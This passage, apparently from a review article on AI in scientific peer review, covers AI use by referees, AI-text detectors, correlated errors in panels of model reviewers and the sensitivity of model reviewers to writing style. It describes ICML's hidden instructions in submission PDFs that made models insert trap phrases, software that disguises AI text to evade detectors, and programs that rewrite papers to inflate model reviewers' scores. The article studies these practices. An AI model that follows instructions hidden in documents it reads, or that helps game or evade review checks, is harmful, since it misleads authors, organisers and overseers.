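Surveys give higher numbers because they also cover uses that leave no trace in the text. The publisher Frontiers reported in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) that 53% of reviewers use AI tools, based on a survey of 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025. The share was 31% in North America, 46% in Europe and 77% in China, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026).

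NISO also reports that 24% had used AI for peer review in 2024, which would mean use had more than doubled. However, Briefly's summary of Nature's story, *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review*, describes nearly a quarter of respondents as having *increased* their use. If that is what the survey asked, the 24% doesn't measure how many people used AI a year earlier.

IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), a survey in the physical sciences, found less use, with 32% of respondents having used generative AI when reviewing. A 2024 survey by the publisher Wiley found 12%. Only 348 of the 30,570 people IOP Publishing invited responded, about 1%. The 12%, 32% and 53% come from surveys with different questions, fields and response rates, so they don't show a trend. Together, they suggest that a large minority of referees, and possibly a majority, now use a model in some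 way.

### Do AI-assisted reviews raise scores?

Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, tried to measure the effect of AI-assisted reviews on ICLR 2024. They ran GPTZero, another commercial detector, on all 28,028 reviews. After subtracting its false-positive rate, which was 1.7% on reviews from before ChatGPT, they estimated that referees wrote at least 15.8% of the reviews with AI assistance. About half of the submissions received at least one review that GPTZero flagged.

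They first compared reviews of the same paper. AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19) on ICLR's scale from 1 to 10. When an AI-assisted review and a human one gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

To estimate the effect on acceptance, they paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. Both papers had to have the same number of reviews, and the second paper's scores had to include all the human scores of the first. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted 8 could match a paper with human scores of 5, 6 and 7. If several papers qualified, a program picked the one whose abstract and reviews were closest in meaning to those of the first paper.

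Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted (p = 0.024). For borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points above a baseline acceptance rate of 73.6%.

The comparison of scores controls for differences between papers but not between referees. If inexperienced referees are both more generous and more likely to use a model, AI-assisted reviews would have higher scores even if the model had no influence on them. *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) reports a similar comparison for ICLR 2026, where fully AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.4 and fully human ones 4.1. Emi argues that scores would be equal if referees had used AI only for wording, so they must have let it judge the papers too. But the scores could also differ because referees who use AI differ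 from those who don't, or because they reviewed different papers.

The acceptance result is weaker still. Papers could be paired with a text similarity as low as 0.1, where 1 means identical, so some pairs may have had little in common. The effect also seems too large. ICLR papers had about 3.8 reviews each, so adding 0.14 points to one review score raises a paper's average by only 0.04, which seems too little to raise the acceptance rate by 3 percentage points. Area chairs may have found the AI-assisted reviews especially persuasive, or the paired papers may have differed in ways that the matching missed. The effect could also be partly luck, since a p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points.

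ICML's randomized trial can't settle this question, because it compared two policies and not reviews written with and without a model.

### The papers ICML rejected

In March 2026, ICML punished referees who had agreed not to use a language model and then used one. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers hid instructions in the submission PDFs, where a person wouldn't see them but a model would read them. The instructions were to include certain rare phrases in any review the model wrote. A referee whose review contained those phrases had almost certainly given the PDF to a model.

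The organizers found the phrases in 795 reviews (about 1% of all reviews) by 506 referees. They deleted these reviews and removed 51 referees who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 referees, 398 were reviewing because ICML required it in return for a submission. ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to these 398 referees, about 2% of all submissions, which also penalized the referees' co-authors.

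This evidence is much stronger than a detector's result. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of flagging even one innocent referee by coincidence at 1 in 10,000. A person also checked every case, since a referee might have noticed the hidden text and mentioned it in the review. The marks show only that a referee used a model, not that the review was bad or that the model judged the paper. Under a total ban, however, any use broke the rules.

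The method misses a lot of undeclared use. It catches referees who upload the PDF and paste in the output, but not those who rewrite the text. Some models also ignored the instruction. Kim and colleagues report that the marks appeared in around 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, while 22.5% of the referees who answered their survey admitted to breaking it. The marks also appeared in about 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, but ICML didn't punish those referees. The method will probably catch fewer people next time because it is now widely known.

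### Why detectors risk false accusations

ICML deliberately avoided general AI-text detectors. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) show why in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They took 3,499 conference reviews from 2017 or earlier, which people must have written without a language model. They had models write new reviews of the same papers, expand the main points of the old reviews, or polish the old reviews without changing their content. With some further variants, this produced 50,156 reviews.

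They tested five detectors. The two commercial ones did best, and the table gives the share of reviews that each labelled fully AI-generated. The AI text here comes from the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts:

| How the review was written | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| By a model, with a basic prompt | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| By a model, with added reviewing advice | 99.3% | 95.8% |
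| By a model, from a referee's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| By a referee, then polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| By a referee alone | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Many conferences allow polishing, so the fourth row shows false accusations. Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% error rate would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations among the 75,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2025. That assumes every review was written by a human and then polished. If only 30% of them were, there would be about 700 wrongful accusations, which is still far too many if the penalty is losing a paper.

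Referees who use a language model to polish their reviews can also trigger a detector unintentionally. If they attach the manuscript or don't tell the model to preserve the content, it sometimes adds new points, and Pangram labelled around 20% of reviews polished in these ways as AI-generated. Other referees can try to hide their use of a model with software that disguises AI text. This software reduced the share of AI reviews that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated from 100% to 44.6%, although Pangram labelled most of the rest mixed.

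Given these results, Pangram's 21% is better read as the share of reviews in which a model supplied most of the wording. Careful polishing can't explain much of it, since even if every referee had polished a review, the errors would add only about three percentage points. But Pangram nearly always flags reviews that a model expanded from a referee's own points, so some unknown part of the 21% contains a referee's own judgment of the paper.

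Detectors are better suited to enforcing a total ban, because polishing a review with a language model then breaks the rules too. They would lead to few false accusations but would miss many minor violations, since Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human-written.

For its 2026 conference, ICLR used detectors only to decide which reviews area chairs should look at. It promised to act only on concrete evidence, such as made-up references or false claims about the paper. This policy protects honest referees and targets the harm directly, since a careless review is bad for authors whether a person or a model wrote it. But it would miss a fluent AI review without obvious mistakes.

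### What the rules allow

Kim and colleagues compared the rules of computer-science conferences and a few journals for 2025 and 2026:

| What referees may do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Use no model at all | CVPR 2026 and ECCV 2026 (computer vision) |
| Improve the language of a review | CHI and other ACM conferences, Nature, PNAS |
| Also get help with concepts or background | NeurIPS 2025, ACL Rolling Review |
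| Use a model without a list of banned tasks, if they disclose it and take responsibility | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 (language models) |

Medical journals are stricter than AI conferences about referees using AI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* compares the policies of 48 leading medical journals and 63 AI conferences in May 2026. Of the journals, 28 (58%) banned referees from using AI, compared with 13 of the conferences (21%). Another 17 conferences had no policy, compared with one journal. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Zhuang and colleagues, which found that most large publishers forbid referees to use AI to write or help write reports. Many research funders have similar bans for people who review grant applications.

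The usual reason for restricting referees' use of language models is confidentiality. A manuscript or grant application contains unpublished ideas, and a referee who pastes it into a chatbot gives it to a company that may store it or train on it. Of the 18 medical journals that allow some use of AI, 15 forbid uploading the manuscript. This is a strong reason to restrict which tools referees use, but not to ban models altogether, because a journal could provide a private one. Nature already lets referees share manuscripts with private, secure tools. The confidentiality argument is even weaker at ICLR, which posts anonymous submissions online during review.

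The second reason is accountability. Editors choose referees for their expertise and expect them to stand behind what they write, which is difficult for someone who hasn't formed an opinion of the paper. The third is consent, since authors who submit to a conference expect its referees to judge their work. ICML addressed this by letting authors rule out the use of models in reviewing their own papers.

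Bans alone evidently don't stop referees from using language models. IOP Publishing points out that many of its respondents used AI even though many publishers forbid it. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now lets referees use a model for limited help, but they must disclose it and submit both their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. A large mismatch between the original and the final review counts as misrepresentation and can get all of the referee's own submissions rejected. Organizers can therefore check more than writing style, but a referee can still hide the use entirely or have a model write the "original" too.

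### AI text in the human baseline

Undeclared use also means that studies comparing models with human referees may count AI-written reviews as human. If 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were AI-written and these were spread randomly across papers, about 61% of papers with four reviews would have at least one (1 − 0.79⁴). *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* compares GPT-5 with the referees of 50 papers from that conference. Those papers had about 190 reviews (3.8 per paper), of which about 40 would be AI-written at the same rate.

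This can make a model look better than a referee when it isn't. Suppose that two people's scores for the same paper correlate at 0.25, and that a model's scores also correlate at 0.25 with a person's. The model then agrees with people exactly as well as they agree with each other. Now suppose that 21% of the referees submit a model's review and score, and that two models' scores correlate at 0.60. If human and AI scores have the same average and spread, the model's measured correlation with a referee is

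0.79 × 0.25 + 0.21 × 0.60 = 0.32

The human baseline rises much less, because both referees in a pair used a model only 4.4% of the time (0.21²):

0.956 × 0.25 + 0.044 × 0.60 = 0.27

The model now seems to beat the human baseline, although its agreement with real people hasn't changed.

The true effect on scores is probably smaller, since many referees who let a model write the text may still choose the score themselves. The low correlation between referees' scores at ICLR 2026 also suggests that shared use of models hasn't made referees agree much. The overlap of criticisms is more vulnerable to undeclared use because it depends on the text itself. Liang and colleagues found more AI text in the reviews that were most similar to the other reviews of the same paper.

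Researchers who don't want to use reviews from before ChatGPT could run a detector and drop the reviews it flags. Errors matter less for this purpose, because nobody is accused of anything, and a model-polished review that the detector misses still contains a person's criticisms. However, at ICML 2026, Pangram classified only 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, and only 59.0% when the referee had asked for the ban. A strict filter would therefore discard around half of the reviews, and the rest might come from unusually conscientious referees.

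## Panels of model reviewers and the errors they share

If two referees paste a paper into the same chatbot, the area chair gets two reviews but little more information than one would provide. A conference that deliberately combines the scores or criticisms of several model reviewers, called a panel, can have the same problem. When reviewers tend to be wrong about the same papers in the same direction, their errors are correlated, and averaging their scores doesn't remove those errors.

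### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

Suppose that n reviewers score a paper, and that each score is the right score plus an error. The reviewers are equally accurate, so every error has the same variance v, and the errors of any two reviewers correlate at c. The sum of the errors then has a variance made up of n terms of v and n(n − 1) terms of cv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

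v(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

If m reviewers made independent errors, the variance of their average error would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent reviewers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Eight reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent ones. If each of n reviewers has error variance v and any two reviewers' errors have correlation c, the variance of the panel's average error is cv + (1 − c)v/n. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but not the first, which comes from the error they all share. The effective number of independent reviewers therefore never exceeds 1/c, which is about 3.3 when c is 0.3.

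| Reviewers (n) | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The formula leaves out any error that is the same for every paper. If all the models score every paper two points too high, their average is also two points too high, but a conference can correct for that by raising its acceptance threshold.

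Pooling criticisms differs from averaging scores because only one reviewer needs to notice a problem. In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, the best single system found 71 and all the systems together found 93. Refine.ink, a commercial review tool, found the most errors that every other system missed, though at a high cost per error. A panel can therefore be much better at finding problems than at scoring papers. But Litvak didn't count false alarms, and pooling reviews also combines their mistaken criticisms.

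### Eight models on 1,404 submissions

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei and colleagues, 2026), posted on December 3, tested panels of up to eight models on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. The models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families. The researchers compared the models with recorded human judgments at four stages: the independent reviews, the rebuttal, the discussion and the area chair's decision.

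Individual models' scores agreed with referees' scores about as well as referees' scores agreed with each other, and Kimi K3's agreed most. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 referees, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the referees' errors.

If each model is as accurate as a referee and referees' errors are independent, the formula gives a correlation c of roughly 0.24 to 0.33 between the errors of eight models worth 2.4 to 3.0 referees. Referees' errors are also somewhat correlated, so the real value is probably a bit higher.

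A panel worth two or three referees may be a reasonable deal. Conferences often assign three or four referees to a paper, and eight AI reviews would cost less than $3 at the 33 cents per review that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez paid. But adding more models wouldn't make the panel much more accurate.

The panel's eight reviews combined missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that referees raised. In the study of ICLR 2026 papers described earlier, GPT-5 alone covered 52% of referees' weaknesses. The other seven models may therefore add little, although the two studies used different papers. According to Newsroom America, the researchers used software to judge which weaknesses the models had missed and checked its judgments against human annotations. The main measure gave the models no credit for problems that only they had raised.

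The models' shared errors persisted through the rebuttal, discussion and decision, although these stages give referees a chance to correct one another. The models' assessments shifted together. One likely reason is that they all read the same rebuttal, so a persuasive but wrong reply can mislead the whole panel.

During the discussion, the models' ratings moved closer to one another but didn't agree any better with human ratings. An area chair should therefore give less weight to eight similar scores after a discussion than to eight similar scores before it. In Bast's experiment, however, discussion among human referees brought the rankings of two separate committees closer together, which couldn't have happened if referees had only copied colleagues on their own committee.

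In the final stage, nine models each decided whether to accept the papers. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. If nine models each disagreed with the conference 30% of the time, independently of one another, all nine would disagree with it on only about 0.002% of papers, so even the lower figure shows how much the models have in common.

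The gap between 11.2% and 5.8% probably overstates the harm done by AI reviews. The real area chairs had based their decisions partly on the human reviews, so those reviews make the decisions easier to predict. The decisions were also noisy, since a second committee at NeurIPS reached a different verdict on about a quarter of the papers. When the nine models disagreed with the real decisions, they may sometimes have agreed with what a second committee would have decided.

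### Models from different companies make similar mistakes

Studies of other tasks suggest that models also share errors outside peer review. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another, Stanford's Helm. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers counted how often a pair chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

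When two models both answer a Helm question incorrectly, they would choose the same one of its three wrong options a third of the time by chance. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

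Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement between models in a way that accounts for their confidence. For each question, they calculated the probability that two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. They averaged this over all the questions and corrected it for chance, as in Cohen's kappa, using the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy.

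For example, suppose two models assign an average probability of 0.8 to the right answer on questions with four options. If they are independent and spread the remaining 0.2 evenly over the wrong options, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.75 would then give a similarity of (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28, whereas independent models would score 0.

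Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so question difficulty didn't explain the trend.

Both studies probably overstate how much models share errors, because they treat all wrong answers as equally likely to be chosen. Exam writers deliberately include plausible wrong options, and two people answering independently would often choose the same one. The finding that more capable models share more errors is also less certain than it looks, because when an answer key is wrong, strong models that all find the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. Still, both studies found this pattern using different measures, which is a reason to doubt that better models will make panels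 more independent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer for each of the 1,000 items. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could raise that number to at most 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

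The panel of models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of items, so people also shared errors, but fewer than the models did.

Models might fail together simply because some questions are hard. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tested this on 27,842 questions. The median similarity between models was 0.498 on Goel and colleagues' measure. After adjustment for question difficulty, the median correlation between the models' remaining errors was about zero.

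However, such adjustments normally estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. A question that every model but few people got wrong would therefore count as hard, and the adjustment would hide the models' shared error. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a question, and found that it explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy on the main dataset and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Using finer categories of difficulty raised this to 13.5%. This suggests that the questions models fail together are often hard for models in particular.

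A panel that fails because a paper is hard to judge misleads an area chair as much as one that fails for any other reason, but the cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If difficulty caused the failure, the conference needs more capable reviewers, and a different mix of equally capable ones won't help.

### Remedies for shared errors

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including diversifying the models, highlighting missed weaknesses, and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

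It's important to ask for both the effective number of independent reviewers and the panel's accuracy, because reviewers' errors can become less correlated while the panel becomes less accurate. For example, if eight reviewers each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, their average score has an error variance of 0.39. Adding independent random noise with a variance of 0.5 to every score lowers the correlation to 0.2 and raises the effective number from 2.6 to 3.3. But it also raises the error variance of the average to 0.45, so the panel scores papers less accurately.

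The company that made a model is a poor guide to which errors it shares with other models, which limits the most obvious remedy, diversifying the panel. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 for two models from the same company and at 0.39 for models from different families. The three pairs with the most similar errors all combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9. Going from nine judges to seven explains less than half of that drop. The rest arose because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

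Highlighting missed weaknesses can make reviews more complete. But if every model gets the same hint, their scores may all move in the same direction, which makes the panel less independent. Discouraging conformity can stop models from copying one another during the discussion, but it can't remove errors they already shared in their first reviews.

Different prompts don't seem to help much either. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the answers, and made the models' choices more random, and the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, even though the weights were based on the correct answers, which a conference wouldn't have.

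Choosing panel members that complement one another looks somewhat more promising. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) studied 32 models on the same kinds of language tasks. Together, the models matched the spread of human opinion only as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 people would, and an unlimited number of similar models would be worth at most 4.0 people. But in panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with much weaker ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the errors more varied. The removed models ranked between first and sixth for accuracy but were largely redundant, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

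These gains are small, and finding the right replacements took a large set of items with human labels. A conference could use past papers for this, but it would have to repeat the work whenever the models changed. Li, Yu and Li also show that the effective number depends on the measure used. When measured by how varied their errors are, the same 32 models were equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people.

Adding a human referee should help more than adding models. Suppose the eight models in the example above are joined by an equally accurate referee whose errors are independent of theirs. With the best weighting, the group is worth 3.6 independent reviewers (2.6 + 1), more than any number of models could reach alone. But the referee's score would need 28% of the weight. In a simple average of the nine scores it would get 11%, and the group would be worth only 3.1. Wei and colleagues likewise consider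 AI reviews useful for raising concerns but warn against letting a panel score papers without a person involved.

### Are the models wrong, or the referees?

Wei and colleagues define a scoring error as a departure from human judgment. If eight models all notice that a paper's main comparison is unfair and its referees don't, their correct judgments count as eight correlated errors. This is a serious objection to this definition because referees agree so little with one another.

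Noise in the human scores can make models' measured errors correlate even when the models share no mistakes. Suppose that all models and referees make independent errors with variance v, and that the benchmark is the average of three referees' scores. The benchmark's error then has variance v/3 and is part of every model's measured error. The measured errors of any two models have a covariance of v/3, and each has a variance of v + v/3, so they correlate at 0.25.

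The comparison with referees partly answers this point. If Wei and colleagues measured both groups' errors against the same kind of benchmark, noise in the benchmark affected both groups and can't explain why the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the referees'. But the models could still share a correct view that referees lack.

Some evidence from outside peer review supports the objection. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 confident errors by Jev, a model built for judging text against written criteria. Three general language models each repeated 80 or 81 of them. For 72 of the errors, several people had rated the same text, and in 62 of those cases they disagreed with each other. It's doubtful whether the models were wrong in those 62.

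There is also good evidence that models share real mistakes. Most of the questions in the leaderboard studies have a definite right answer. Kohli repeated the panel test on comparisons with fixed correct answers, and the models' errors correlated at 0.44, slightly more than on items judged against human opinion. In Litvak's test, every system missed the same seven deletions, though nobody tested whether human referees would have noticed them.

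Both explanations are probably true of some papers, and existing studies can't say in what proportion. Three kinds of evidence would help:

- Referees and models could review the same papers with planted errors, and researchers could count how often two reviewers miss the same one. If two models each catch 60% of the errors independently, both will miss 16%. If both miss 30%, their misses correlate at 0.58. A much lower figure for pairs of referees would show that the models share blind spots, because the researchers know that the errors are there.
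- Specialists could examine the papers on which the whole panel disagrees with the referees, and judge each side's criticisms without knowing who made them. Each criticism would need several specialists, since the pairs of experts who assessed criticisms of Nature-family papers often disagreed about which were wrong.
- Researchers could test whether the gap between the panel's score and the referees' score predicts something that neither controls, such as whether a result later replicates. If papers that the panel liked more than the referees did turn out better than the referees' scores suggest, the panel knows something that the referees don't.

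Huang and Zhou's citation study came close to the last of these and gave slight evidence that the model detected something the referees missed, but it covered only one weak model and a small sample of papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* also compares AI reviews with outside signals, such as citations and acceptance. Its best system, OpenAIReview running GPT-5.5, picked the better of two papers by these signals 83.0% of the time. This strong result doesn't separate the two explanations, because acceptance depends on the referees and the figure includes papers on which the models and referees agreed.

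### Fewer different opinions

Shared errors also affect conferences that have never set up a panel, because reviewers who use language models without declaring it can create one by accident. If 21% of reviews are AI-written and spread at random, about 20% of papers with four reviews have at least two AI-written ones. If the errors of two such reviews correlate at 0.6 and all the others are independent, the four reviews of a paper with two AI-written ones are equivalent to 3.1 independent reviews. This is a modest loss, but the area chair doesn't know which papers it affects.

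*Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found signs that reviews of the same ICLR paper have become less independent in what they criticize, and not only in their wording. It used a language model to extract the separate claims in each review and group the ones that matched. The results can't show how much of the loss of independence comes from language models, partly because many uses leave no trace in the text. Also, the reviews from before 2026 are final versions, while the later ones were taken during the discussion phase, so only the comparison between 2026 and 2027 covers the same stage.

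Baumann and colleagues describe a "hivemind effect" in AI reviews, which agree too much, about the same paper and across different papers. Agreement across papers may do more harm in the long run. Authors usually send a rejected paper elsewhere, where referees with different tastes may accept it. If every venue relied on models with the same blind spots, a paper whose merits they missed would be rejected everywhere.

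Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated this problem in hiring. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for a job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have gotten none (0.75 to the 20th power). Some of that 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, just as some papers deserve to be rejected everywhere. But a good applicant whom the models misjudged had little chance of finding a firm whose model judged them differently.

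## How writing style and AI authorship affect model reviewers

A language model can rewrite a paper in minutes without adding any new research. If a model reviewer then gives the paper a higher score, either the paper has become easier to understand or the score reflects something other than the research. A model reviewer might also give higher scores to papers written entirely by a model, because their text resembles its own.

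### The same research in different words

*Style over Substance?* tests the effect of wording alone. It uses 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted, drawn equally from 21 research areas. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways, under instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. Two versions were both grammatical, but one was meant to sound more like a native speaker's English, with a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences. The other two were a confident version with more boosters (words like "clearly" and "demonstrates") and a cautious version with more hedges (words like "may" and "suggests"). Six models then reviewed each version separately on a ten-point scale, without figures or appendices.

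Fluency made almost no difference. None of the six models significantly preferred the native or the non-native version, and the average scores for the two never differed by more than about 0.1 points. The test could detect a preference, since GPT-5.5 favored the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one when told to put substantial weight on linguistic style.

Confidence mattered for every model:

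| Model reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average scores (confident, cautious) | Standard deviation of repeat reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6, 3.5 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6, 4.2 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7, 4.5 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2, 6.7 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0, 7.7 | 0.49 |
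| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1, 5.3 | 0.85 |

The last column shows how much each model's score varies when it reviews the same unchanged paper more than once. The effect of confidence was smaller than this variation for every model, so an author couldn't reliably notice it by comparing one review of each version. Over thousands of submissions, though, the random variation would average out, and cautious authors would still get lower scores on average.

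The effect on verdicts was sometimes large. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21.0% of papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. Confident wording therefore raised its acceptance rate by about 18 percentage points, partly because its average scores for the two versions fell on either side of the threshold. Gemma 3's scores moved slightly more, but they were so far above 4.5 that its verdicts almost never changed.

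The models seem to have penalized hedging more than they rewarded confidence. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, about nine times the originals' 1.5, while the confident versions were fairly close to the originals at 0.8. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. In a further test with three of the models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores for all three, while removing boosters significantly affected only Claude's scores.

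*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 100 ICLR 2025 papers. Cautious rewrites lowered scores from Gemini 2.5 by 0.52 points and from GPT-5.1 by 0.26. Bold rewrites also lowered scores, by 0.10 and 0.24 points respectively. For comparison, telling the models that a paper came from a lesser-known institution lowered its score by 0.72 points on average. Conferences can prevent that bias by hiding authors' names, but this doesn't remove the effect of wording.

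It's difficult to change how confident a paper sounds without changing what it claims. In *Style over Substance?*, the rewrites scored close to the maximum on automated measures of similarity to the originals. But in the confident version of one published example, a statement that a rewrite "should preserve" a paper's content became a statement that it "preserves" the content. This turns a requirement into a claim that the requirement has been met. A careful referee might also react differently to the two sentences, so part of the measured effect may be a response to differences in meaning.

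### Revising a paper to suit the reviewer

The rewrites in these experiments followed fixed instructions, but an author could instead revise a draft repeatedly in response to a model's reviews. Hatzel and colleagues simulated this with 984 language-processing papers, using Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor for ten rounds. When they allowed only superficial edits, 36% of papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. To see how much scores changed without edits, they also had the model review the original papers again, and 27% of scores rose while 28% fell. Superficial edits therefore raised scores slightly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and by more for papers the conference had rejected.

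Surprisingly, scores rose less when the editing model was allowed to fabricate evidence than when it was not. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the edits may have introduced inconsistencies that the reviewer penalized, or that the model's safety training may have kept it from inventing much. The second explanation fits the edits, almost all of which added to the description of methods.

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, report much larger gains from a program built to raise scores, which they tested on more than 500 recent preprints. The program could rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction, related work and discussion and rephrase its technical sections, but it had to keep every experiment, figure, equation and number. After at most eight rounds, scores from three models had risen by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers had gained at least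 one point. The average gain ranged from 0.91 points for GPT-5-mini to 1.47 for Claude Sonnet 4. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to influence.

Changing how a paper presented its contribution and its place in the field worked better than polishing sentences or tables. In one example, the model first criticized a paper for using only two datasets, then listed the same two datasets as a strength after the revision, and the score rose from 3 to 6. The evidence was as thin as before, so the higher score can't be a reward for clarity. But when a paper's weakness was a concrete gap in its experiments, gains usually leveled off at a score of 5.0 to 5.5. Attempts to defuse criticism also made it more severe in 31.6% of rounds.

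The two studies' results may differ mainly because they chose revisions differently. Yang and colleagues' program kept a new version only if its reviews had improved, while Hatzel and colleagues' program continued editing whether or not the score went up. Keeping only the versions that score better makes a search more effective, but it also favors versions that happened to get generous reviews. This would exaggerate the gain unless the final version got new reviews.

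An author can get a higher score without trying to manipulate the reviewer. On a subset of papers, Yang and colleagues also tested a program that revised repeatedly in response to reviews but had no instructions to manipulate the reviewer. It gained 0.90 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.55 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than half as much as the full program. A single rewrite gained only 0.33 and 0.25. A conscientious author who keeps taking a model's advice could therefore have a considerable advantage over one who doesn't.

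### When better prose deserves a better score

Reviewers can legitimately give some credit for good writing. Conferences ask referees to score presentation, and a clear paper is easier to check and build on. Better writing can also reveal that the research was stronger than it first appeared. If authors explain a proof properly, a reviewer who had doubted it should raise the soundness score as well as the presentation score.

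In *Style over Substance?*, the confident versions got more favorable comments on presentation, which is reasonable, but also on methodology, theory and contribution. A higher score for soundness or significance is harder to justify when the reviewer has learned nothing new about the research. The models had the tables and equations and could judge the evidence directly, so they didn't need to rely on words like "may" and "suggests" as clues, even if authors who hedge probably do have weaker evidence. Penalizing hedging also gives authors a reason to leave out honest qualifications, which would make papers less trustworthy.

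Style also affects human referees, although the evidence is thinner. *Style over Substance?* cites a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, in which the same scientific content got lower ratings when the English seemed non-native. The experiment used only abstracts, and Politzer-Ahles and colleagues called the evidence preliminary. A 2014 study of submissions to the journal *Stroke* found lower acceptance rates for authors from non-English-speaking countries, even after adjusting for other factors, but these papers may also have differed in ways the study couldn't measure. In a simulated review published in 2024, writing style was modestly associated with referees' recommendations.

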